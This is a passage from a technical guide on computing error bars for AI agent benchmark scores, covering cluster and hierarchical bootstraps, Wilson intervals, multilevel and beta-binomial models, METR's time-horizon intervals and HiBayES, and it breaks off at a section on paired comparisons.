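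With a dozen clusters or fewer, a clustered standard error should not be the only basis for a claim. MacKinnon and colleagues advise trying several methods to see whether they agree, and they favour the jackknife and a resampling method called the wild cluster bootstrap. If the scores are success-or-failure, an evaluator can instead take the first run of every task and compute the exact binomial interval. This throws away the other runs, but it needs no approximation if the tasks are independent. An evaluator can also limit the claim to the tested tasks and use the error bar for the fixed-task rate. Splitting the clusters to get more of them does not help, since the smaller clusters would no longer be independent.

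### What to report

Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score, along with the number of questions and the number of clusters. For agents, the reader also needs the number of runs per task, the unit of clustering, the weighting and the multiplier. The six-task result could read "50% (standard error 19.8 points, clustered by task; 6 tasks, 5 runs each, equal weight per task; t interval with 5 degrees of freedom)." With so few tasks, the evaluator should also print the six success counts.

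A plus-or-minus sign without a label is easy to misread, especially when a table contains more than one kind of error. In the results of *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, the model Fable 5.1 scores 47.5, with a range of 46.4 to 48.5, and has a test pass rate of 86.1% ± 1.6. The range is a 95% interval, but the 1.6 is a single standard error, clustered by task. With 14 degrees of freedom, it corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±3.4 points. The paper explains both kinds of error in its text and in the table's caption.

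## Bootstrap intervals and where they fail

The formulas in the last section give the standard error of an average, but some scores are not averages. METR, for example, reports the length of task that an agent can complete half the time, which it reads off a fitted curve. There is no convenient formula for the standard error of this number. The bootstrap estimates it by treating the observed results as if they were the population and simulating repeats of the evaluation.

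To bootstrap a score, an evaluator draws a new set of results at random, with replacement, from the original set until the two are the same size. Some results appear several times in the new set and others not at all. The evaluator computes the new set's score and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The standard deviation of these scores estimates the standard error. The range from their 2.5th to their 97.5th percentile is a 95% interval, called the percentile interval.

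More redraws make the calculation more stable, but ten thousand redraws of six tasks contain no more information about other tasks than the six tasks do.

### Four ways to redraw thirty runs

The bootstrap standard error depends on what the evaluator resamples. In the six-task example, an agent attempted each task five times and succeeded 5, 5, 4, 1, 0 and 0 times. Four versions of the bootstrap give four different standard errors for its 50% success rate.

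| What the evaluator redraws | Standard error | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs within each task | 4.2 points | How much would the score change if the agent ran the same tasks again? |
| All 30 runs as one pool | 9.1 points | How much would it change with 30 new tasks, one run each? |
| Whole tasks, with all their runs | 18.1 points | How much would it change with six new tasks, five runs each? |
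| Tasks, then runs within each task | 18.6 points | The same as the row above, but with run noise counted almost twice |

The first version keeps the tasks fixed, so it estimates the error of the fixed-task rate. Four of the six tasks ended the same way in all five runs, so all the variation comes from redrawing the runs of the other two. The resulting standard error is slightly smaller than the 4.7 points from the fixed-task formula in the last section, because redrawing K runs understates the variance within a task by a factor of (K − 1)/K. With two runs per task the standard error is about 29% too small, and with one run it is always zero.

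The second version reproduces the formula for independent runs. The third is the cluster bootstrap, which gives a standard error of 18.1 points, matching Miller's clustered formula. With only six tasks, we can enumerate all 46,656 equally likely redraws, and the 95% percentile interval is 17% to 83%.

The fourth version, the hierarchical bootstrap, redraws tasks and then redraws the runs within each one, which counts run noise almost twice. The agent's 4 successes in 5 on the third task are partly luck, and that luck is already in the task averages, whose variance is V_task + V_within/K. Redrawing whole tasks reproduces this variance. Redrawing the runs as well adds (1 − 1/K) × V_within/K more run noise, so with five runs per task the noise counts 1.8 times.

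For most agents the double count does little harm. With an intraclass correlation of 0.66 and five runs per task, it widens the interval by about 4%. It matters when runs of the same task are nearly independent.

*bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), a post by engineers at the job-search company Indeed, tested this in a simulation. A simulated model sorted inputs into four categories and was right 70% of the time. The engineers drew 200 inputs with five answers each, computed the intervals, and repeated this 2,000 times to see how often each type of interval contained 70%.

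| What the bootstrap redraws | Coverage | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole inputs, with all five answers | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Inputs, then answers within each input | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Inputs, with one answer picked at random for each | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Inputs, with the five answers reduced to the most common one | 0% | 8.9 points |

The intraclass correlation in this simulation was only 0.025. At that value, the calculation above gives a hierarchical interval 31% wider than the cluster interval, which matches the simulation.

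The third method's interval is too wide, even if users will see only one answer, because it gives the uncertainty of a score based on one answer per input, while the evaluator's score averages five. The last method estimates the accuracy of the majority answer, which can differ from the accuracy of a single answer. With two possible labels, a model that is right 70% of the time is right about 78% of the time when it takes the majority of three answers, so an interval around the majority's accuracy will miss 70%. An evaluator who retries an agent and keeps the majority result has the same problem.

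### What the statistical literature says

In *Bootstrapping clustered data* (2007), Field and Welsh compared ways of resampling grouped data and found "excess variation" in the two-stage method, which evaluators now call the hierarchical bootstrap. They judged it inferior to the alternatives they studied. They also found that the cluster bootstrap consistently underestimates the variance when there are few clusters. Saravanan, Berman and Sober, who applied the hierarchical bootstrap to neuroscience data in 2020, also describe it as more conservative than the cluster bootstrap.

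Evaluations that run every task on the same environment seeds need a different method. Their results form a table with a row for each task and a column for each seed, and neither the rows nor the columns are independent groups. McCullagh proved in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (2000) that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for the average of such a table. Owen's *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) proposes resampling rows and columns separately and keeping the cells where they meet. This method counts noise specific to one combination of task and seed about three times, so its intervals tend to be too wide, which is usually safer than too narrow.

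For simple averages, the bootstrap has little advantage over a formula. Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated. In Indeed's simulation, a normal interval built from the averages of each input had 94.7% coverage and was nearly the same width as the cluster bootstrap interval. Indeed's engineers still prefer the bootstrap as a default because it also works for scores with no simple formula and for scores such as average cost, where a few very expensive runs skew the distribution.

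### Leaving out a level

Counting noise twice makes an interval slightly too wide, but leaving out the level with most of the variance is much worse. D'Oro and colleagues simulated evaluations with success rates and noise levels taken from DigiWorld, their benchmark of mobile apps, and added one level of resampling at a time. Resampling only the runs gave intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the environment settings as well (such as user data and visual theme) raised this to 56%, and also resampling the scenarios, which are the task templates, raised it to 95%.

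All three versions redraw the runs, so the simulation doesn't show whether redrawing whole scenarios with all their results would have been enough. The algebra above suggests it would. In DigiWorld, agents succeeded in all recorded runs of about 32% of the configurations and in none for the other 68%, so there is little run noise to count twice.

D'Oro and colleagues selected the 15 apps by hand and treat them as fixed, so they don't redraw them and each app contributes equally to every bootstrap sample. The interval therefore applies to new scenarios in these 15 apps. A claim about mobile apps in general would require redrawing the apps as well, which would probably widen the interval.

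### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known agent score that relies on a bootstrap. Each task in its suite has a length, which is the time a skilled human needs for it, and the lengths range from about a second to more than 20 hours. An agent typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve for the probability that the agent succeeds on a task of length t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

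Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so tasks from large families count for less.

To get an interval, METR redraws the roughly 80 families, then the tasks within each family, then the runs of each task. It recomputes the weights, refits the curve and records the new h. Reproducing the analysis takes about 300,000 curve fits, mostly for these intervals. Because this hierarchical bootstrap resamples at three levels, it counts some of the variation between tasks and runs more than once. The large number of families prevents the worst small-sample problems.

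The intervals around METR's time horizons have often extended a factor of two in either direction, and they widen as agents approach the longest tasks in the suite. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, more than four times the estimate. One of the researchers behind the measurement wrote in January 2026 that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

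In March 2026, METR tested how much its estimates depend on its own choices. At that time, Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon METR had measured, 11 hours 59 minutes. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced that estimate by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, the estimate changed by 5% to 10%. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research engineering. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its runs, and Opus 4.5 in 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks a few tasks can change a horizon a great deal, which the width of its intervals also implies.

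### Errors that stay the same in every redraw

METR's bootstrap resamples tasks and runs, but every resample uses the same type of curve, human completion times and kind of task. An error in any of these shifts the estimates from all the resamples together and does not widen the interval.

The choice of curve is one example. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. These failures flatten the fitted slope, which for a strong model moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. When METR left out one family at a time and predicted its results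 from the rest, a curve with the same slope for every model did best.

Bootstrap intervals also do not account for mistakes in the fitting method, because every refit repeats them. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit contained a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. All the earlier intervals had come from thousands of refits with the same penalty.

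The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates the time, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizon changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere between 0% and 60% for the leading models.

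In principle, the bootstrap could resample the human times too, but most of METR's longer tasks have no measured time. The times also depend on conventions, such as how to average several human times. METR uses the geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean would make the times about 25% longer on average.

The largest gap in what a bootstrap interval covers is the kind of task. METR's suite consists mostly of self-contained software and research problems that a program can grade. METR reports that the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that require an agent to look at a screen. Resampling the software tasks could not produce a difference that large.

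METR says that the alternative analyses it tested generally leave the estimates inside its intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. This is reassuring about each alternative on its own, but several of them lower the horizon, so an interval that allowed for all of them would probably extend further down.

Some papers list what their intervals leave out. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), a test of a multi-step financial pipeline, says its bootstrap describes variation across the selected cases, not uncertainty about deployed systems. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) resamples its test prompts 2,000 times and says the intervals omit differences between training runs and errors by the AI judge. The claim about judge errors is only partly right. The intervals already reflect judge errors that vary at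 random from prompt to prompt, because those errors add to the spread of the scores. They miss the error of a judge that is too lenient on every prompt, because it shifts all the scores together.

### Few clusters

With few clusters, the percentile interval from a cluster bootstrap is about as narrow as the uncorrected clustered interval in the last section, and it needs the same two corrections.

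Some benchmarks have very few clusters. *AstroAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents that plan space missions, has five cases in each family. This allows only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible resamples, so the paper enumerates them all. It warns that five cases give a limited picture of the uncertainty and that the intervals do not measure variation between repeated runs. That variation can be large. In one family, the same agent averaged 43.8, 26.9 and 34.0 out of 100 in three repetitions on the same five cases, although a technical fault caused one zero in the first repetition.

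The most useful measurements for grouped data come from Kylie Anglin's *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, which studies programs that classify texts. In its simulation, each person writes several texts, so a person corresponds to a task and a text to a run. The classifier is right 90% of the time on average, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. The samples have between 5 and 50 people, with about 3 or about 30 texts per person.

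With 30 texts per person, a standard interval that ignored the grouping had about 65% coverage, meaning it contained the true rate about 65% of the time. Coverage for the ordinary cluster bootstrap never reached 95% and stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people. Anglin tested adding an invented person with one correct and one incorrect text before resampling. With 20 people and this repair, coverage was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap. With three texts per person, coverage for the repaired cluster bootstrap stayed close to 95%, and coverage for the repaired hierarchical bootstrap was consistently above 95%. Anglin therefore recommends the cluster version for small groups. For larger groups, she recommends a formula based on the effective sample size and the t distribution, or the hierarchical version when no formula exists.

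By contrast, the Indeed paper found the cluster bootstrap accurate and the hierarchical one too wide, but it used 100 to 400 inputs, where the corrections for few clusters hardly matter. With 20 people, an interval needs to be about 10% wider to allow for the small number of clusters. The hierarchical bootstrap counts the noise twice, which also widens the interval by about 10% at Anglin's intraclass correlation and 30 texts per person. It probably did well because these two errors roughly cancelled.

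This is not reliable in agent evaluations. With an intraclass correlation of 0.66 and ten runs per task, the double count adds only about 2%, so the interval from a hierarchical bootstrap over 20 tasks would still be too narrow. Applying both corrections directly to the standard error from the cluster bootstrap is better. This also works for scores with no standard error formula, if their bootstrap values roughly follow a bell curve.

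The wild cluster bootstrap, which MacKinnon and colleagues favour, tests a proposed population rate. It subtracts that rate from each task average, randomly flips the sign of each difference, and checks how often the flipped data lie at least as far from zero as the real data. Six tasks have only 64 sign patterns. In the six-task example, 8 of the 64 are at least as extreme as the data when the proposed rate is 95%, so the p-value is 12.5% and the test does not reject that rate. By symmetry, it does not reject a rate of 5% either. With five tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%, so this version of the test can never reject any rate at the usual 5% level.

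### Tasks that all pass or all fail

A bootstrap can only redraw results that the evaluator has observed. If every run succeeded, every redraw scores 100%, and the interval has zero width however many redraws there are.

This is common when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. Anglin found that when the true rate was 95%, percentile intervals contained it in only 38% of samples of ten independent observations and 66% of samples of twenty. Most of these misses occur because every observation is a success, which makes the interval 100% to 100%. With ten observations, this happens 60% of the time. When an interval missed, its lower end was usually above the true success rate. For a failure rate, the upper end is then too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

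A common refinement, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, adjusts the percentiles for bias and skewness. It helped in Anglin's simulations, but remained unreliable below about 50 observations for a true rate of 90% and below about 75 for a rate of 95%. For ordinary accuracy with 200 inputs, Indeed found no measurable difference.

Agents often succeed on every run of a task or fail on every run, because many tasks are either easy or impossible for them. D'Oro and colleagues simulated three runs of each configuration with rates taken from DigiWorld. The normal interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time, mostly because it shrank to a point. They recommend the Wilson interval, which in effect adds about two successes and two failures to the data and stayed close to 95% coverage even with a single run. For an agent that fails all three runs, the Wilson interval is 0% to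 56%.

*What Structurally Breaks an Agent* (2026) checked its test system with a scheduler that acts at random, whose chances of success can be calculated exactly. On one group of tasks the chance was 1 in 70, and the scheduler failed all 256 times, which had a probability of about 2.5%. It always succeeded on the easiest group and never on the others, so every bootstrap redraw scored 25% overall and the interval had zero width. The Wilson interval for the 1-in-70 group extends to 1.48% and just includes the true value of 1.43%. The paper calls the bootstrap band degenerate and says that neither the zero score on that group nor the zero-width band proves that success is impossible.

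*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), which tests whether attackers can extract memorised text from a model, also warns that a bootstrap over only zeros does not establish zero risk, and gives exact upper limits instead. *AstroAgentBench* says that an all-zero interval reflects only the five zeros observed, not performance on unseen cases. An agent that scores on 40% of cases would still fail five in a row about 8% of the time.

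Observing a few failures only partly solves the problem. In the earlier test of 100 tasks, two tasks failed every time. About 13% of the cluster bootstrap's redraws contain neither task, so the lower end of its 95% interval for the failure rate is 0%. The full interval is 0% to 5%, compared with an exact interval of 0.2% to 7%.

Anglin's repair, intended for these cases, adds one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling. For independent observations, this raised coverage to at least 95% in all the conditions tested, including samples of ten. The repair also works for scores with no simple formula.

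Adding an invented task helps much less when the runs of a task nearly always agree. Suppose all six tasks in the earlier example had succeeded five times out of five. The invented task, with one success and one failure, supplies only 2 of the 32 runs, so with equal weight per run the repaired cluster bootstrap gives an interval of 88% to 100%. But if runs of a task always agree, the 30 real runs are equivalent to six successes in six runs, for which the exact interval is 54% to 100%. Keeping one run per task before adding the invented success and failure gives a closer interval, 62% to 100%. Anglin's simulation had an intraclass correlation of about 0.1, so its good results with the invented person do not carry over to agents with values above 0.5.

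### How laboratories report bootstrap intervals

OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* (April 2025) describes 95% intervals for the single-attempt success rate, computed with a bootstrap that redraws the model's attempts at each problem. This is the first of the four versions above, which gave 4.2 points, compared with 18.1 from redrawing tasks. The card says that this method captures randomness between attempts but not all the variation between problems, so the intervals can be too tight for very small datasets, especially when a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts.

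This caveat understates the problem. An interval for the population rate must include both the variance between problems and the variance between attempts. Both contributions shrink in proportion to the number of problems, so a larger dataset does not change the ratio between the widths of the two intervals. With ten attempts per problem and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, resampling only the attempts makes the interval for the population rate about 3.3 times too narrow, whether the test has 20 problems or 2,000. OpenAI's method is right for a claim about only the problems in the test, apart from its weakness with few attempts.

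Anthropic seems to use a similar method for some charts. Ian Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, quotes the label "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" from Anthropic's recent benchmark results. This probably means that Anthropic resampled the attempts at each problem and kept the problems fixed. Arawjo points out that it is unclear from the label whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals and, if they are confidence intervals, at what confidence level.

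Single standard error bars are about half as wide as 95% intervals. In the example above, a reader who mistakes standard error bars that include only run noise for 95% intervals on the population rate will underestimate the uncertainty by a factor of about 6.5. Arawjo found that most laboratories that print error bars use standard errors, often without a label. The only report he saw with clearly labelled 95% intervals was METR's. He also cites a survey of 445 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which used any statistical test.

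*PersistBench* (2026) tests whether language models use stored memories when they should not. To compute its intervals, it resamples prompts with replacement, keeps all the answers to each chosen prompt together, and reports the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting failure rates. It states the assumption that the prompts are independent and representative of the wider set of situations.

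## Multilevel models as an alternative

A multilevel model treats the difficulties of the tested tasks as a sample from a single distribution and estimates that distribution together with the agent's score. Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap need no assumption about how difficulty varies from task to task. By making this assumption, evaluators get estimates for individual tasks as well as an overall rate, and they can analyse unequal numbers of runs, several levels of grouping and several agents in one calculation.

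### Agent, family and task effects

The usual version works with log-odds, the scale that Hardy and colleagues used for leaderboard data. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance of success, 2 to 88% and −2 to 12%. For a run of one task,

log-odds of success = agent effect + family effect + task effect

Suppose an agent has an effect of 1.0, the tasks from one repository are harder than usual (−0.5), and one task in that repository is fairly easy (+0.8). The log-odds add up to 1.3, so the agent succeeds on that task 79% of the time.

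An ordinary regression would estimate each task effect from that task's runs alone. For a task with five successes in five runs, the estimate would be infinite. A multilevel model avoids this by treating the task effects as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ_task, and the family effects as draws from another with standard deviation σ_family. It estimates both standard deviations from the data.

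Statisticians also call this a mixed-effects logistic regression or a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). *Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez et al., 2025) used one to analyse eight language models on a mathematics benchmark, with three runs per setting.

Evaluators commonly fit the model by maximum likelihood or Bayesian analysis. Maximum likelihood finds the parameter values that make the observed results most probable. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses which parameter values are plausible before the evaluator sees any results. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution, and a 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability.

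### Tasks with few runs

An agent with an effect of 2 on unrelated tasks with σ_task = 3 would succeed 72% of the time, averaged over all tasks. Its intraclass correlation would be 0.52, close to the average for the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the model's estimate of this agent's success rate on a task whose runs all ended the same way.

| Runs of the task | All runs failed | All runs succeeded |
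|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 86% |
| 5 | 11% | 95% |
| 20 | 3% | 98% |

The observed rates are 0% and 100% in every row. The model pulls them towards the average, strongly after one run and only slightly after twenty. Statisticians call this shrinkage or partial pooling. It helps because run noise makes observed rates more spread out than the true rates, as Milletarì and Kundu note.

When every task has the same number of runs, shrinkage hardly changes the overall score because the upward and downward adjustments to task estimates roughly cancel. It matters more when estimating scores for single tasks or when the number of runs varies widely across tasks.

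### The typical task and the average task

The same fitted model gives both the fixed-task rate and the population rate. To get the fixed-task rate, the evaluator converts the estimated log-odds of each tested task into a probability and averages the probabilities. To get the population rate, the evaluator simulates thousands of new tasks, drawing a family effect and a task effect for each, and averages their probabilities. Repeating the simulation for many plausible values of the agent effect and the standard deviations gives an interval for the population rate.

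The agent effect alone doesn't determine either rate. In the example, an agent effect of 2 means 88% success on a typical task (one whose own effect is zero), but the average over all tasks is 72%. A task easier by 3 raises the success rate from 88% to 99%, while a task harder by 3 lowers it to 27%, so hard tasks lower the average much more than easy tasks raise it.

The gap matters most for rare failures. If the log-odds of failure on a typical task are −5 and σ_task is again 3, the agent fails 0.7% of the time on the typical task and 7.6% on average across tasks. Regression software normally prints the agent effect, so an evaluator who converts it directly into a failure rate would understate the average failure rate about elevenfold.

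### The beta-binomial model

A simpler model drops the log-odds and draws each task's success probability directly from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, the mean μ and a concentration φ. The smaller φ is, the more the tasks differ, and

ICC = 1/(φ + 1)

With φ = 2 and a mean of 50%, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example. With φ below 2 and the same mean, they concentrate near 0 and 1.

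If a task has s successes in K runs, its estimated success probability is

(φμ + s)/(φ + K)

This is the rate the evaluator would get by adding φ invented runs with the average success rate to the real ones. φ is one when the intraclass correlation is 0.5 and nine when it is 0.1. For the agent in the table above, with φ = 0.92, the formula reproduces every entry to within about a percentage point. The estimate can depend heavily on the intraclass correlation. If an agent leaks a password in 2% of runs overall and in the only run of one particular task, the estimated leak rate for that task is 51% with an intraclass correlation of 0.5 and 12% with 0.1. Running the task again would be a far better way to find its leak rate than relying on either estimate.

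In the simple beta-binomial model, μ is already the population rate, so the confusion between typical and average tasks doesn't arise. But when several agents attempt the same tasks, the model doesn't account for a task being hard for all of them. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek combine the two approaches, using one parameter for each agent's ability, one for each task's difficulty, and a beta distribution for the remaining variation. This markedly improved the fit on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools.

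### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a Bayesian framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, with three worked cases.

The first case is Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The multilevel model estimated Claude's success rate as 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). The plain average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them were reasoning questions. HiBayES put the overall rate midway between the two domains, with an interval that spans both. Luettgau and colleagues regard the plain average as an overestimate, but it estimates a different quantity, because it weights each question equally instead of each domain. Averaging the two domain rates by hand also gives about 66%, so the multilevel model's contribution is the wide interval, which reflects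 how little we can infer about other domains from two.

In the second case, with two language models on four benchmarks, the multilevel model suggested similar differences to ordinary t-tests.

The third case is the most relevant to agents. Luettgau and colleagues ran o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview on the 165 questions of GAIA, varying how much o1 and o3-mini reasoned before answering. They did up to ten runs per question and setting, for 11,650 runs in total. On most questions, the runs either all succeeded or all failed.

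Luettgau and colleagues fitted three statistical models. In the fullest, the log-odds of success depend on the language model, the difficulty level, the amount of reasoning and the question. Each combination of these factors then gets its own success rate from a beta distribution whose mean is the resulting probability. The second model drops the beta distribution, and the third also drops reasoning. The researchers compared the three using WAIC, which estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data. The model with the beta distribution scored best, and they recommend beta-binomial models for agent evaluations.

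They also take this result as evidence that reasoning affects performance, but the comparison is weak evidence because the winning model differs from the third in two ways. The estimated effects of reasoning are more direct evidence. They were clearly positive for o3-mini at all three difficulty levels and for o1 on easy and medium questions, but not for o1 on hard questions.

HiBayES also treats two language models as equally good when one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe because a handful of runs gives an interval wide enough to contain almost any other, so a barely tested agent would count as equal to a well-tested one.

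### Regression intervals in NIST AI 800-3

Keller and colleagues fitted GLMMs to their results for the 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages).

NIST compared three methods for estimating generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. The simple average gave the widest intervals. A method that uses repeated answers to each question without a regression gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest. All three gave similar accuracy estimates.

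The first gain comes from extra runs and needs no new assumption. The second comes from assuming that question difficulties follow a particular distribution, which leaves fewer unknowns to estimate. NIST also tested the method on simulated benchmarks and found that a well-specified GLMM uses the data more efficiently. If the assumed distribution is wrong, the interval may be too narrow.

The regression also gives information about the benchmark. The language models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other on whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the answers to each question were more consistent, and the questions differed more from one another. Extra runs of the same questions would therefore help less with the table problems than with the arguments. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty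 ratings were only weakly related to the difficulty the GLMM estimated, so evaluators shouldn't rely on such ratings to balance a test.

### A comparison of four interval methods

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 ICML paper, compares intervals that ignore grouping, a bootstrap over individual items, a cluster bootstrap and Bayesian multilevel models. It applies them to question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark, where it also varies the amount of data.

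The two methods that ignore grouping gave biased estimates that could make differences between language models look significant when they were not. The Bayesian models were less biased on the question-and-answer benchmarks. On the agent benchmark, the estimates paired with the cluster bootstrap changed substantially with the amount of data, while the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to it.

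The researchers recommend HiBayES, a package they built, so independent replication would be valuable. Stable estimates can also be inaccurate, because a prior pulls estimates from small samples towards the same values each time, even if those values are wrong. Nobody knows the true effect of reasoning on a real agent benchmark, so a fairer test is to simulate data with a known true value and count how often each method's interval contains it. In the earlier simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, the Bayesian model did best on this test, which supports the ICML paper's recommendation, though the clustered intervals lacked the usual corrections for few clusters.

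### Priors, shapes and small numbers of tasks

The most common objection to Bayesian methods is that the result depends on the prior, and this dependence is stronger when there are few tasks. The GAIA analysis in HiBayES uses a half-normal prior with scale 0.5 for σ_task, which makes values above 1 unlikely. But σ_task is nearer 3 for an agent whose runs on the same task usually all succeed or all fail. If the effects of 165 tasks were known exactly and had a standard deviation of 3, this prior would lower the most probable estimate to about 2.8, which is harmless. With only six such tasks, it would lower the estimate to about 1.7 and make the interval for the agent effect about 40% too narrow. The beta distribution in the preferred HiBayES model can account for some of the missing variation, but a plain multilevel logistic model with the same prior has no such component.

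Luettgau and colleagues reply that a prior is at least explicit, so other researchers can criticise it. They recommend mild priors and a prior predictive check, in which the evaluator simulates results from the prior alone and checks whether they look realistic. This check would probably catch the problem just described. With σ_task = 0.5 and a typical success rate of 50%, nearly all tasks would have success rates between 27% and 73%, unlike in most agent results. An evaluator can also refit the model with a wider prior and report both intervals.

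With few tasks, the data may provide almost no information about the intraclass correlation, which the interval depends on. In the earlier example, an agent succeeds in all five runs of all six tasks. If runs of a task always agree, there are in effect six successes, and a Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior for the success rate gives a 95% interval that starts at 59%. If the runs are independent, there are thirty successes and the interval starts at 89%. The thirty results fit both possibilities equally well, so the prior for the intraclass correlation determines where between 59% and 89% the interval starts. This interval is still more useful than the clustered standard error, which is zero here, but the evaluator should explain how it depends on the prior.

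Multilevel models also require an assumption about the shape of the distribution of task effects. A normal distribution gives every task some chance of success, but a task may be impossible for an agent, perhaps because the agent lacks a necessary tool. After 20 failures, the model in the table above would still estimate a 3% chance of success per run, which, if constant, would mean a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 runs. This error affects the population rate for single runs much less, because the data determine the average fairly directly whatever the shape of the distribution.

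Evaluators can partly test the shape. NIST notes that GLMMs offer some ways to check their assumptions and that these checks can reveal problems with a benchmark's design. Evaluators can also use WAIC to compare how well different shapes predict the data, as in the GAIA analysis, but the shape that predicts better may still be wrong.

### Checking by outsiders, and a refit of METR's data

Anyone with a table of results can recompute a clustered standard error in a spreadsheet, but checking a Bayesian analysis takes the code, the priors and some training in the method. HiBayES runs four separate simulations for each model and requires several diagnostic checks before the output can be trusted. Luettgau and colleagues rate the effort of quality control as high. Publishing the results of every run along with the code largely solves this problem, because others can then fit a different model.

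METR publishes such data for its time horizons, and the blog post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* uses them for a Bayesian refit. METR's standard curve assumes that tasks that take humans equally long are equally hard. The refit gives each task its own difficulty, which depends on the human time plus a random part. The random part turned out to be so large that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer.

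The post distinguishes two meanings of an 80% time horizon. One is the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty for that length. The other is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length. The two agree at 50%, but at 80% the second is much shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the refit gives 21 minutes for the typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. The post argues that METR was in effect reporting the typical-task horizon and so overstated what users can expect about tenfold.

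A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the random-task version. METR fits its curve to the runs of all tasks at each length, so the hard tasks already lower and flatten it. For the most recent agent in the refit, the researcher compared METR's horizon of 42 minutes with about 110 minutes for the typical task and 5 for the random one. The post's author agreed that calling METR's method a typical-task estimate had been wrong.

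That leaves a gap between 42 and 5 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, also for randomly chosen tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. They suspected that the refit counted errors in the human times as real differences in difficulty, because it handles estimated times the same way as measured ones. The author agreed that this could explain the short horizons, but also said that 80% horizons depend heavily on the prior.

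The two Bayesian models therefore disagree by more than a factor of ten, although they were fitted to different versions of METR's data. METR (2026) reports that its own intervals usually span a factor of two in each direction, which is much less than this disagreement.

The refit's forecasts also depend on modelling choices. Four shapes for the growth of agents' abilities fitted the data about equally well. The 95% interval for when the time horizon reaches 125 years of human work is June 2031 to October 2033 with steady exponential growth, and July 2028 to March 2032 with one faster-than-exponential shape. Each interval is valid only if its shape is correct.

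## Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Developers often want to know whether a new agent is better than the old one, or whether a safeguard lowers a failure rate. Both questions are about the difference between two scores, and the error of that difference depends on whether the agents attempted the same tasks. If they did, a task that is hard for both agents lowers both scores and leaves the difference unchanged. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by analysing the difference on each task instead of the two overall scores.

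### What pairing removes and what it leaves

Suppose agents A and B each run T tasks K times. On any one task, each agent's average is its true success probability plus run noise. The difference between the averages therefore varies for two reasons. One is that the gap between the true probabilities, a and b, changes from task to task:

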